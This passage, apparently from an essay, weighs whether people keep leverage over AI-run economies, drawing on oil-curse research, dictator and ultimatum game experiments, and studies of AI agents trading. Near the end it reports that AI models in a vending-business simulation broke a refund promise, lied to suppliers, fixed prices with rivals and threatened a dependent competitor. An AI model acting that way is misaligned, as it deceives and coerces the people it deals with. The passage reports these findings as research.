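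If the later rates stayed constant for 20 years, an authoritarian country without oil would have about a 53% chance of becoming democratic. The chance would be 27% for an oil producer and 14% for a major one.

This reply is convincing about recent decades. It also supports the usual explanation, because oil began to hold back democracy at about the time rulers gained control of the money. But Andersen and Ross say they cannot prove that nationalisation caused the change. In the version of their analysis closest to Haber and Menaldo's, the overall effect of oil is clearly negative only if the dividing line falls in 1982 or later. Andersen and Ross also estimate that oil explains only about 3% of the variation in democracy scores among oil producers after 1984.

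Even if oil is harmful mainly when the state owns it, private ownership of AI may not offer the same protection as private ownership of oil. An AI company could offer to replace a government's civil service and army, which the foreign oil companies could not do because they sold only fuel.

Most of this research is about autocracies that stayed autocratic. Studies of whether oil weakens existing democracies disagree, and some find that it makes them more stable. The evidence of milder harm is better. Ross lists seven studies of regions within countries, including Brazil, India and the United States, and all seven found that windfalls help elected officials stay in office longer. In Brazilian towns, a 10% increase in money from the federal government went with a rise of 10 to 12 percentage points in the corruption that random audits uncovered. This evidence suggests that a democracy that came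 to depend on AI revenue would be more likely to get entrenched and corrupt politicians than a sudden end to elections.

Newer studies have not settled the matter. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, by Andersen, Hamang and Ross, examined 36 countries whose oil production had fallen for at least ten years and found that they became more democratic once the decline began. This fits the idea that rulers who run short of oil money must rely on taxpayers again, but AI revenue would not run out as oil revenue does.

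Other results favour the sceptics. *New evidence on the oil democracy nexus*, a study of 100 developing countries from 1935 to 2014, found that the apparent curse depended on which other factors the analysis included. Guyana began producing oil in 2019, and Swenson and Schmoll's *Ballots over Barrels* found none of the fundamental political changes there that the theory predicts. But a few years may be too short a test, since Ross's review suggests that oil protects rulers through years of high income rather than a brief windfall. Schmoll and Swenson write in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse* that researchers still have no consensus.

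### Norway had its institutions first

Norway is the standard example of a country that escaped the resource curse. Its national oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, over $300,000 for each Norwegian, and the country is still one of the most democratic in the world. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, whom Drago and Laine quote, stresses that Norway was already a stable democracy before it found oil, and had been since independence in 1905, with working courts, a critical press and a competent civil service that took few bribes.

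Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, tested whether earlier democracy protects countries more generally. They studied 12 countries that had passed their peak of oil discoveries, the point after which new finds become rarer. They expected rulers to try harder to keep power after the peak, because there was less oil left to share. For each country they built a "synthetic control", a weighted average of other countries that had resembled it beforehand but had no such oil shock. If the real country and its synthetic control follow the same path for years and then diverge, the gap is an estimate of oil's effect.

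On average, the oil countries ended up 8% less democratic than their synthetic controls. India and Colombia, which were already highly democratic before the peak, showed no significant change. These are only two countries, but Norway's experience also suggests that democratic institutions can survive a large influx of oil money if they are already strong.

Norway is weak evidence that democratic institutions could survive if the state no longer needed its people, because the Norwegian state still needs them. Oil provides only about 30% of government revenue. Norwegians still staff the ministries, the police and the army, and a general strike would bring the country to a halt. The people who vote on what to do with the oil money are also the people the government relies on for almost everything else.

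If strong institutions have to come first, countries should build them before AI revenue becomes large. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI, argues that governments should pass it now, while they still have a reason to care about their citizens. An early tax would provide money for people without work. But a later government could repeal the tax or spend the money on something else, unless people could still stop it.

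### What oil never took away

Equally rich oil states can treat their people very differently. *The Intelligence Curse* cites a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept the oil money, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. *Position* wrongly claims that most citizens of Oman and Saudi Arabia live in abject poverty, which obscures the most informative part of the evidence, the difference between equally rich oil states.

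Eibl and Hertog think that a ruler's generosity depends on how much he fears losing power. All else being equal, they expect oil-rich rulers to enrich themselves and provide little for their people. But a credible threat of revolt can push these rulers to build a welfare state, as it did in most of the Gulf monarchies and especially in Oman, where rebels fought the government in the south until the mid-1970s. Omanis had little to withhold from a government that did not depend on their taxes, but their ability to retaliate seems to have been enough to get them a welfare state.

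The Gulf states also show that how useful people are does not reliably predict how well they are treated. Foreign workers do much of the labour there but have far fewer rights than citizens, many of whom hold comfortable government jobs. Employers can send foreign workers home if they cause trouble, an option rulers generally don't have with citizens.

Withdrawing cooperation can be powerful in an oil state too, if the government needs the people who do it. In Iran in late 1978, striking oil workers cut off most of the country's exports. The following February, the army's commanders declared themselves neutral, and the monarchy fell. The Shah had enormous oil revenues, but he needed workers to pump the oil and soldiers to defend him.

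A simple example shows the difference between what oil changes and what AI could change. Suppose a ruler faces demands for better schools and hospitals, which would cost 25. If he refuses, people strike and riot, so he loses some revenue and has to pay to put down the unrest. He would spend at most the sum of these two costs on concessions.

| What the state lives on, and who enforces order | Revenue lost in a strike | Cost of putting down unrest | Most the ruler would concede |
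|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' taxes, human soldiers | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| Oil, human soldiers | 5 | 30 | 35 |
| AI, human soldiers | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| AI, AI-run police and army | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The first three rulers pay for the schools and hospitals, but the last does not. With these invented numbers, AI revenue alone leaves people only slightly worse off than oil revenue. They become much worse off when AI also does the policing, because repression is then cheap. Studies of oil states are therefore fairly good evidence about a government that no longer needs taxpayers, but they cannot show what a government would do if it also no longer needed soldiers.

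Drago and Laine accept that fear of revolt has helped people in autocracies, but doubt it would for long once a government had advanced AI. A ruler who gives in to a revolt still has no economic reason to look after people, and can return to repression when the danger passes. AI surveillance could also identify rebels before they organised, and cheap drones could defeat them if they did. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same, and add that police and soldiers would lose their chance to refuse orders. This may take longer than either paper suggests, since rebels can use drones and AI too. But governments can buy more of both, and can restrict what everyone else may own.

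A democracy might keep protecting its people longer than an autocracy would, because its leaders would have to break the law to ignore an election. In the past, leaders who tried this needed the cooperation of soldiers, police and officials, who could stop them if enough refused. Norway's institutions have never operated without that protection.

### When AI obeys its owners

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes humanity as a whole losing power. The forum essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that states may stop serving most of their citizens, but argues that some people would keep power unless AI was misaligned. If AIs earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AIs do earn wages, people can tax them at more than 50%. The leaders of the main AI powers and companies may number only a few dozen. With honest AI advisers, they would know if they were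 about to lose control. A group that small could also agree on limits, because its members would deal with each other repeatedly and could punish cheaters. The essay's guess is that all humans losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power among humans or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

Kulveit and colleagues would answer that competition forces leaders to hand over control, because a company or army that checks every decision its AI makes will lose to one that doesn't. The essay itself describes how this might happen without any AI seeking power. In its scenario, some 20 AI companies in several rival blocs sell systems that flatter their users and play down the danger. More and more people come to accept that AIs should pursue goals of their own, and those who object use AI less and control a shrinking share of the economy. The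 essay describes this scenario as more plausible than expected, but still finds it hard to believe that leaders who could see it coming and had strong reasons to stop it would let it happen.

The essay is more convincing on this point, at least for AI that is honest and obedient. *Gradual Disempowerment* does not explain in any detail how a president or chief executive with such an AI would lose control of it. But the essay's objection applies only to people who already own or command AI. For everyone else, the essay and the paper predict about the same loss of influence, though they differ over who would gain that influence.

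Those few could decide to look after everyone else, and if AI made them rich enough, it would cost them almost nothing. Human rulers have faced a similar choice. Oman's record suggests that Equatorial Guinea's president could have saved a great many children with part of the country's oil income, but he did not. The owners of AI might be kinder than he was, and in a country with millions of shareholders and working courts, they would also be harder to separate from the public. Still, the example shows that a low cost is not enough to make human rulers help either.

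The group in control could also become smaller. A dictator has to share his wealth with generals and police chiefs because they could overthrow him. If AI forces obeyed him alone, he could stop paying them too. Generals, ministers and executives therefore have a selfish reason to oppose giving one person sole command of such forces, and for now they have the power to refuse. Suppliers who control the chips and electricity that AI needs are in a similar position. The interests of these groups only partly overlap with the public's, because dividing control of AI among a few hundred powerful people would protect them but not the public.

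## Experiments on how people treat those who cannot refuse

Oman and Equatorial Guinea differed in many ways besides the threat of revolt, so we cannot tell from their histories how much that threat helped Omanis. Laboratory experiments can change one person's power to refuse while keeping everything else the same. The stakes are usually a few dollars and most participants are students, but these experiments are the closest thing to a test of Hume's expectation that people would be gentle to creatures who could not resist them.

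### What the power to refuse is worth

In the ultimatum game, a proposer receives a sum of money and offers part of it to a stranger, the responder. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed, and otherwise both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer, and a proposer who expected this would offer as little as possible. In the dictator game, the stranger cannot refuse, so the first player alone decides how much to give.

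Proposers in the ultimatum game offer much more than the minimum. Oosterbeek, Sloof and Kuilen (2004), in *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments*, combined 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers offered an average of 40% of the sum and responders refused 16% of offers. Oosterbeek and colleagues estimated that the share offered fell by less than six percentage points between the smallest sum and the largest, which was about a sixth of a year's average income.

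These offers don't prove that proposers are generous, because most responders refuse offers of 20% or less. Suppose a proposer with $10 expects a responder to always accept $4 but to refuse $2 six times out of ten. Even a completely selfish proposer would offer $4 and keep $6, because offering $2 would leave only $3.20 on average.

The dictator game removes this reason to give, because the recipient cannot refuse. *Dictator Games* (Engel, 2011) found that dictators gave away 28% of the money on average, 12 percentage points less than proposers offer in the ultimatum game. These averages come from two reviews that selected their experiments differently, so *Social preferences across different populations* applied the same criteria to both games. Average offers were 41.5% in 96 ultimatum results and 25.3% in 144 dictator results, a gap of 16 points. Correcting for journals' preference for certain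 results reduced the gap to 12 points.

The power to refuse therefore adds between an eighth and a sixth of the total sum to the average offer, and about two-thirds of what proposers offer does not depend on it. It adds somewhat less to what responders take home, because those who refuse get nothing. If the refused offers averaged 25% of the sum, responders would have received about 36% on average.

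Dictators varied widely in how much they gave, even though the average looks encouraging for people without leverage. In Engel's review, 36% gave nothing, so someone who depends on a single dictator has more than a one-in-three chance of getting nothing.

### A little power and none at all

People are more likely to lose their leverage over AI gradually than all at once, so it matters how the strong treat those who have only a little. Suleiman (1996), in *Expectations and Fairness in a Modified Ultimatum Game*, varied the responder's power by letting both players keep a fixed fraction of their proposed shares after a refusal. A fraction of zero gives the ordinary ultimatum game, in which a refusal leaves both with nothing. When the fraction is one, refusing has no effect and the responder is as powerless as in the dictator game. At 0.8, refusing an offer of $2 out of $10 cuts the proposer's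 $8 to $6.40 and the responder's $2 to $1.60.

Güth and Kovács (2000), in *Why do people veto?*, report that offers in Suleiman's experiment were about 50% higher when a refusal destroyed at least 80% of the money than when it destroyed 20% or none. But proposers offered more to people with no power at all than to people who could destroy only 20%.

Güth and Kovács used the same rule with 80 students at the University of Debrecen in Hungary. The 40 proposers each had 3,000 forints (about $12) to divide and made one offer for each level of power.

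| What both players keep after a refusal | Average offer |
|---|---|
| Nothing (ultimatum game) | 36% |
| One third | 28% |
| Two thirds | 25% |
| Everything (dictator game) | 12% |

The powerless did worst in this experiment, perhaps because of its design. Each responder also had 1,500 forints to bid for the power to refuse. Proposers may have felt less obliged to people who already had money, and may have cared less about people who could have bought some power and failed to. Even in the dictator game, responders ended up with about 40% of the total if their own money is included.

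The responders expected far more than they received. Before the first round, they predicted that a proposer they could not refuse would give them 34% on average, but they got 12%. In the second round, with a new partner, they still expected 29% and got 11%. They also bid less for a strong power to refuse than for a weak one, perhaps because they did not want to destroy money. People who overestimate how generous the powerful will be may give up their leverage too readily.

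*Less power or powerless?* (2008) also used a modified ultimatum game but reported a different result. Offers fell as the balance of power shifted towards the person making them, but rose again when the recipient had no power at all. The psychologists attributed the rise to people feeling responsible for the welfare of someone completely powerless. The recipients did not foresee this and preferred to have some power.

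If the powerful owners of AI-run firms reacted in this way, they might treat people who could still cause minor trouble worse than people who could do nothing. That would be a poor reason to give up leverage, because strong leverage still produced the best offers in Suleiman's experiment, and the kinder treatment of the powerless disappeared in Debrecen. Such kindness depends on the strong party seeing the weak one as its responsibility, which the weak party cannot enforce.

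Suleiman's rule makes a refusal cost both players the same proportion of their money. In *What limits escalation?* (Fellner and Güth, 2003), the proportions differ. After a refusal, the proposer keeps a fraction λ of their share and the responder keeps 1 − λ of theirs. Suppose the offer is $3 out of $10. If λ is 0.1, refusing costs the responder 30 cents and the proposer $6.30, so the responder can threaten a large loss at little cost. If λ is 0.9, refusing costs the responder $2.70 and the proposer only 70 cents.

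Proposers were greedier when λ was high. Responders took the strength of their threat into account, but they often punished greedy offers even when this cost them a lot. Willingness to punish at a loss makes a threat more believable. Thompson's model of the zinc thief leaves this out, since people in it let small thefts go. But such spite cannot make up for weakness indefinitely, because a person who gives up $2.70 to cost someone else 70 cents does little to discourage the next greedy offer, especially from an AI whose wealth is growing.

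### When the strong can take as well as give

In the standard dictator game, the dictator can only give, but a powerful AI or its owner could also take, and people behave very differently when the rules allow taking. In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, List (2007) gave pairs of students at the University of Maryland $5 each, and gave the dictator in each pair another $5. Some dictators could give away up to $5. A second group could also take $1 from their partner, and a third could take all $5. In a final version, dictators could take $5, but both players had earned their money by sorting mail for half an hour.

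| What the dictator could do | Dictators | Share who gave something | Partner's average final amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 24 | 71% | $6.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 46 | 35% | $5.33 |
| Give or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | $2.52 |
| Give or take up to $5, with earned money | 47 | 6% | $4.00 |

Giving dictators the option to take $1 from their partners halved the number who gave anything, although nobody had to take. If dictators cared about how much money their partners ended up with, someone who wanted to give $2 would still have given it. List thinks the options change what people regard as acceptable. Keeping everything is the most selfish choice when a dictator can only give, but it looks restrained when the dictator can also take $5.

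Bardsley (2008) had already found this in *Dictator game giving*, which reports experiments that List cites. In the version closest to List's, dictators could give up to seven units or take up to two. Bardsley concluded that giving in the ordinary dictator game may be a product of the experiment itself. Engel's review found that allowing dictators to take had no significant effect, but Zhang and Ortmann repeated the analysis in *The effects of the take-option in dictator-game experiments* and found that it substantially reduced giving. They traced the difference to how Engel had coded the experiments that allowed taking.

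List's dictators were allowed to take all of each partner's $5. On average they left about half of it, but at least half of the dictators took $4.50 or more, while others took little or nothing.

Partners kept more when both players had earned their money. Only 13 of the 47 dictators in the final version took anything, and 31 neither gave nor took. They seem to have respected their partner's property because the partner had worked for it. This gives some support to the hope that human savings would be safe. But the same respect for earnings reduces generosity. When Todd Cherry, Peter Frykblom and Jason Shogren let dictators earn money in a quiz and kept their choices secret even from the experimenters, more than 90% gave nothing. An owner who believed that the wealth from AI was fairly earned might leave other people's savings alone and still see no reason to support people who have none.

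Participants also know that someone is studying them. *Are All Dictator Game Results Artifacts?* describes an experiment by Jeffrey Winking and Nicholas Mizer that avoided this problem. At bus stops in Las Vegas, a man working for the researchers gave people casino chips, saying he was leaving town and had no use for them. The recipients could easily share the chips with another stranger standing nearby. People who knew they were in an experiment did share, but none of the 60 who didn't know gave any chips away, even when the man suggested that they could.

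This is one study of one population, and strangers waiting for a bus don't obviously have a claim on each other's good luck. People also give to charity, tip waiters they will never see again and help strangers in danger. The dictator game probably measures how people respond when a situation suggests that they should share. It is a poor guide to how much of their wealth they would give to the powerless unprompted.

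### Whether trade makes people fairer

The gentle commerce thesis also claims that trade improves people's character. The best-known evidence comes from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and colleagues, who ran the ultimatum game in 15 small-scale societies of hunters, herders and farmers and published the first results in 2001. Average offers ranged from 26% of the sum among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon, who rarely traded outside the family, to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia, who must cooperate to catch anything. Offers were higher in societies where people bought and sold more, and where making a living required cooperation beyond the family.

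The ultimatum game cannot separate fairness from fear of refusal, so a second study in 2010 also used the dictator game, in which the recipient cannot refuse. Henrich and colleagues tested about 2,000 people in 15 populations and measured market integration by the share of food that people bought rather than grew, hunted or gathered. People in more market-integrated communities gave more even in the dictator game. Members of world religions (Christianity or Islam) also gave more. The researchers suggest that trade among strangers requires norms of fair dealing, which people then apply to anonymous partners in an experiment.

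This is some of the best evidence that commerce can teach people to treat others fairly regardless of their leverage. However, communities were not randomly assigned to markets, and people who were already fair to strangers may have found it easier to trade with them. Players may also have treated the game as a kind of market transaction and followed the rules they use in markets. Following those rules does not necessarily mean that they would care for someone with nothing to sell.

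Comparisons between countries suggest the opposite. *Social preferences across different populations* measured economic development by income, poverty and a general index of human development, and estimated offers at the lowest and highest levels in its data.

| Level of development | Ultimatum offer | Dictator offer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 42.5% | 36.5% | 6.0 points |
| Highest | 38.3% | 20.6% | 17.7 points |

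People in rich countries offered about as much as people elsewhere to recipients who could refuse, but much less to recipients who could not. The pattern was similar when the researchers ranked countries by how many people had bank accounts or how easy it was to do business. If living in a market society causes this gap, people in such societies treat each other decently mostly because they have to.

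Part of the difference arises because researchers in rich countries mostly test students in laboratories, where dictators give about six points less than elsewhere. Allowing for this cut the estimated effect of development on dictators' gifts by almost half. The conflict with Henrich's results may also be smaller than it looks, because a move from hunting to regular trade is not the same as a difference in development between two countries where nearly everyone already buys food. Perhaps people's first contact with markets teaches them to deal fairly with strangers, while further economic growth has a different effect.

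In *Valuing Peace* (2019), Saumitra Jha and Moses Shayo randomly assigned market exposure among more than 1,300 Jewish Israeli voters before the 2015 Israeli election. They gave some voters Israeli or Palestinian shares worth roughly $50 or $100 and encouraged them to trade for up to seven weeks. These voters were around five percentage points more likely than those who received no shares to vote for parties that supported the peace process. They also became less opposed to concessions and more aware of what conflict would cost the economy. Their holdings were too small to give them a serious financial reason to change their vote.

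Because this experiment assigned participants at random, it gives stronger evidence that trade changes attitudes than the studies of small-scale societies or Indian ports do. But the traders seem to have learned how much they had to lose from war, which is narrower than a change in character. That lesson protects the other side only while the traders would lose from a war, so it gives no reason to expect peace with a group whose ruin would not affect the market.

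### Mice and markets

Markets might also weaken moral restraint, as the self-destruction thesis predicts. Armin Falk and Nora Szech tested this in *Morals and Markets* (2013), with participants at the University of Bonn. Each participant could save a healthy young mouse or take €10 and let the researchers kill it. The mice were left over from laboratory breeding and would have died without the experiment. Of those who decided alone, 46% took the money.

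In another version, a seller was responsible for a mouse and bargained with a buyer over how to divide €20. If they reached a deal, the mouse died. Of the sellers, 72% were willing to let the mouse die for €10 or less, as were 76% in a larger market with several buyers and sellers. To explain this, Falk and Szech suggested that traders share the guilt, see others trading and pay attention to the bargaining instead of the mouse. In the larger market, sellers could also tell themselves that if they refused, someone else would trade.

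Like the captives on the West African coast, the mice could not refuse a deal that harmed them, though the two parties making it could. Humans might be in the same position if AI-run firms traded with each other in ways that polluted the air or used up land that people needed.

Later work casts doubt on whether the market caused the decline. People who decided alone did so once, while traders had up to ten rounds in which to give in. In *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (2023), Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Yagiz Özdemir ran similar experiments and found that the difference disappeared when people outside the market also faced the choice repeatedly. They concluded that the repetition caused the decline. The original comparison also did not fully separate market from non-market choices, since a person who takes €10 from a researcher in exchange for a mouse's life is already making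 a kind of sale.

In a larger test, also published in 2023, Christoph Huber and colleagues asked many research teams to design experiments on whether competition makes people behave less morally, and ran 45 of the designs with more than 18,000 participants. On average, competition had a small harmful effect, but the results varied greatly between designs. Markets may therefore do some harm to people's morals, but much less than the mouse experiment first suggested. The effect could still be larger in particular markets, such as those where every seller knows that a competitor will take the business if they refuse.

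### Where an AI would get its generosity

An agent that wanted only money would give nothing in the dictator game and would take the full $5 in List's version. Most people do neither, because of dispositions humans evolved in small groups, where generosity could bring allies and a good reputation, and because of norms they learned growing up. People often act on these dispositions even with strangers who can do nothing for them. An AI would have such dispositions only if it acquired them in training, so these experiments are direct evidence only about human owners of AI.

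Training on human writing may pass on some human habits, and researchers have begun testing language models in these games. But copying human behavior would not be enough to keep people safe. A model that behaved like List's students would share money when the situation called for giving, but take about half of what others had when taking was allowed. Developers who want an AI to protect people without leverage would have to make it more dependable than the average student.

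Human owners might also differ from the students in these experiments. Their public reputations should make them more generous than an anonymous dictator, but they may believe they earned their wealth, which made dictators in the experiments less generous. If AI made the economy enormous, though, owners could help people a great deal by giving a small fraction of the share that dictators typically give.

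With such large sums, whether any owner gives at all matters more than how much each one gives, and that depends partly on how many owners there are. Suppose each owner had the same 36% chance of giving nothing as a dictator in Engel's review. With one owner, the chance that people got nothing would be 36%. With ten owners who decided independently, it would be about 1 in 27,000. If each of the ten had only a 10% chance of giving, like List's students when they could take up to $5, it would be 35%.

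The same reasoning is less reassuring for AI systems. People differ in upbringing and temperament, so a selfish person may have generous neighbours. But copies of one AI share the same training, so if one copy sees no reason to give, the others probably won't see one either.

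## How AI agents trade now, and how far AI still depends on people

Games with students show how human owners of AI might behave. AI systems have also begun to trade, so researchers can observe them directly. Most are AI agents, programs in which a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) carries out a task in many steps. They have haggled over second-hand bicycles, ordered meals in simulated towns and run simulated shops. All of them still work for people and run on equipment that people build, so it also matters how quickly this dependence is changing.

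### A flea market run by Claude

In December 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, held a flea market for its staff in which AI did all the buying and selling. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how 69 employees told Claude in short interviews what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and what bargaining style to use. Each person's agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted offers, haggled and closed deals on the office messaging system without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met afterwards to exchange the goods.

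Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, only one of which was binding. In two, including the binding one, everyone's agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. This let Anthropic compare what the same goods sold for with a stronger or a weaker agent.

| Comparison | Result |
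|---|---|
| Deals per person | About 2 more with Opus than with Haiku |
| Price of the same item when Opus sold it | $2.68 higher than with Haiku |
| Price of the same item when Opus bought it | $2.45 lower than with Haiku |
| Average price, Opus selling to Haiku | $24.18 |
| Average price, Opus selling to Opus | $18.63 |

The median price was $12, so a gap of two or three dollars is substantial. Opus sold one broken folding bike for $65, and Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Some of Opus's advantage may have come from finding keener buyers rather than from better haggling. People who told their agents to bargain aggressively also set higher asking prices, and once Anthropic adjusted for this, the instruction had no significant effect on prices.

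People with weaker agents did not seem to notice. Employees rated the fairness of deals made by Opus at 4.05 on average and deals made by Haiku at 4.06, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 meant fair to both sides. They also ranked the four sets of purchases and sales without knowing which models had produced them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's.

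The ranking is weak evidence, because 28 people are too few to distinguish an even split among users from three-quarters of them preferring Opus. Some employees may also have reasonably cared more about which items they got than about a few dollars. The fairness ratings are harder to dismiss, because people rated each deal separately.

### Losses that nobody notices

People who don't see that a bargain is bad will not refuse the next one, complain or sue. Withdrawal and retaliation then don't protect them, even though they are free to use both.

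Suppose a firm's agent can overcharge each of 1,000 customers by $3, and every customer who notices takes away future business worth $10. If they all notice, the firm gains $3,000 but loses $10,000, so it treats them fairly. If only 200 notice, it loses $2,000 and makes $1,000 overall. Overcharging pays whenever fewer than 30% of customers notice. The firm still needs its customers in this example, so market incentives can stop protecting people well before AI-run firms can do without their business.

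Anthropic detected the losses only because it ran the same market several times, whereas an ordinary customer sees one price. Consumer groups could copy the method by sending different agents to the same seller. A person's own agent could also check for bad terms, but it would have to be about as good as the seller's agent, and a large firm can usually afford a better one.

### Skill and leverage

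In experiments with invented goods, stronger models also got better terms. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), models with more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) won bigger discounts as buyers and higher profits as sellers. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) tested newer models in a simulated supply chain, where each side had information the other lacked. Each model in a pair bargained in both roles.

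| Pair of models | First model's profit when selling to the second | Second model's profit when selling to the first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini | $931 | $680 |
| GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max | $616 | $467 |
| Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max | $587 | $315 |
| Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 | $843 | $711 |

In the earlier example, the person and the firm split the gain from cooperating evenly. These results suggest that a more skilled bargainer can get more of the gain even if neither side's fallback changes. People represented by a cheap agent could lose money this way, on top of whatever they lost because firms needed them less.

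The models in some of these experiments were bad at using leverage. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), agents negotiated sales at prices of around $230,000. Their instructions gave one or both sides a good or bad fallback and more or less time pressure. Sellers in a weak position still opened with extremely high prices, and the median price was nearly the same whether the seller's position was strong or weak. The models, which included versions of GPT-4.1, tended to concede more when their position was strong than when it was weak.

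*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) found a related failure in Qwen and DeepSeek models. The models could work out what the other side cared about most but did not use this to get better terms for themselves. When only the seller knew the buyer's priorities, the buyer gained rather than the seller.

Agents like these might not exploit a person whose fallback had disappeared, because they take so little account of fallbacks. That reflects a lack of bargaining skill and isn't evidence of whether they care about the person. Developers have a commercial reason to improve this skill, since customers want an agent that gets them a good price.

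### Buyers that take the first offer

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger simulated market, built mainly by Microsoft researchers. In one version, 100 agents acting for customers searched among 300 agents acting for businesses to find a restaurant with the right dishes and amenities at the lowest price. When the search tool showed them the three best matches, agents using GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Flash got customers very close to the best possible result.

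The agents did worse with a more realistic search tool, and worse still when they had more options. When the number of search results rose from three to 100, the benefit to customers fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see. All the models strongly tended to accept the first proposal they received, so answering quickly gave sellers an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as offering something better did.

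If buyers' agents take the first offer they receive, sellers compete on speed rather than on the attention to buyers' wishes that Simmel described. A person who answers messages between customers will then lose to a program that answers at once, so human sellers could be shut out of a market even if their goods were better. A marketplace could prevent much of this by holding all offers until a deadline, and newer agents may compare offers more carefully.

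The way people write could put them at a similar disadvantage. In *AI–AI bias*, published in the journal PNAS in 2025, Walter Laurito and colleagues had language models, including GPT-4, choose between pairs of consumer products, scientific papers and films, with one option described by a human and the other by an AI. The models chose the option with the AI-written description more often than human raters did. The study had few human raters, and the models are now old. But if agents that choose suppliers or screen job applicants have the same bias, people who write for themselves would lose work without anyone deciding to exclude them. To compete, they would need to pay for an AI to write for them.

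### Models with the upper hand

Language models are often generous in the dictator game, where the other player cannot refuse an offer. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) compared four families of models with human players and found that GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models gave away more than people. In the ultimatum game, where the other player can refuse, only Qwen offered more than people. The other player's power to refuse may therefore affect offers from GPT and DeepSeek less than it affects offers from people. This evidence is indirect because it compares models with people within each game, not the same model's offers across the two games.

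In the ultimatum game, all the models except DeepSeek were willing to accept lower offers than people were. An agent that behaves this way might agree to terms its owner would have rejected. People who let agents answer for them could lose some of the protection they get from being known to reject insulting offers.

These games demand little of a model. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, the model is told that it is paired with another player and must reply with a single whole number out of 100. No one gains or loses real money. The games are also famous, so a model's training data probably includes examples of what a fair answer looks like.

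Models have behaved much less generously when running a business. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has them run a simulated vending machine business for a year and tells them to do whatever it takes to make as much money as possible. In February 2026 it reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had earned more than any previous model, partly through dishonesty. The model promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it, and it lied to suppliers to get lower prices. In a version with several competing agents, it persuaded its rivals to fix prices and sold chocolate bars at a large markup to a rival that had run short of stock.

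In April 2026, Anthropic's safety documentation for Claude Mythos Preview reported that an early version of the model, in Andon Labs' simulation, turned a competitor into a customer that depended on it for supplies, then threatened to cut off those supplies to dictate the competitor's prices. Unlike the negotiators that ignored fallbacks, this model left its competitor with a weak fallback and exploited that weakness.

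The instruction to do whatever it takes invites ruthless behaviour, and Opus 4.6 showed signs of having detected that it was in a simulation, so we cannot estimate from these reports how often a model would cheat real customers. The reports still show that generosity in a dictator game is a poor guide to how the same kind of system will behave when its task is to make money. List's students changed their behaviour similarly when the rules allowed taking.

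All of these agents were under some human control. Developers had trained them to be helpful, people had set their goals, and the people they acted for were subject to ordinary law. If an agent in a real shop refused to pay refunds, customers could sue its owner. Project Deal and the vending simulations show differences in skill and some worrying dispositions, but an AI with its own goals and no authority above it might behave better or worse than these agents did.

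### How much of AI research still needs people

Nobody has measured, for the economy as a whole, how much AI could still produce without people. The best figures come from AI research, where the leading companies track how much of the work their own systems do.

The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026 by Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, found no significant acceleration of the laboratory's research from start to finish, and said that humans remained involved even where AI had automated some components. The news site Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* that AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but that a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

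A few weeks later, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more ambitious, calling recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in recent progress (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute*, adds that agents control an undisclosed share of the laboratory's computing power and use it to run their own experiments for the next Gemini model. Kavukcuoglu still regards full self-improvement as far off. Both accounts may be true, because AI could be doing much of the work without yet having made the whole process faster. But companies also have reasons to sound less confident in a safety report than in an interview.

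OpenAI, the developer of the GPT models, describes a similar division of labour. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) says that the company now has an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028. For now, people set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to release a system. The intern is unreliable on some tasks. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that, without help, OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks related to running finished models.

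These figures don't measure how well AI could work without people. If 88% of code changes involve a human, Google DeepMind would not necessarily keep 12% of its output if its staff left. It might keep almost nothing if the human contributions were essential, or nearly everything if people were mostly approving work that was already good enough. To find out, a company would have to let agents run whole projects alone and compare the results.

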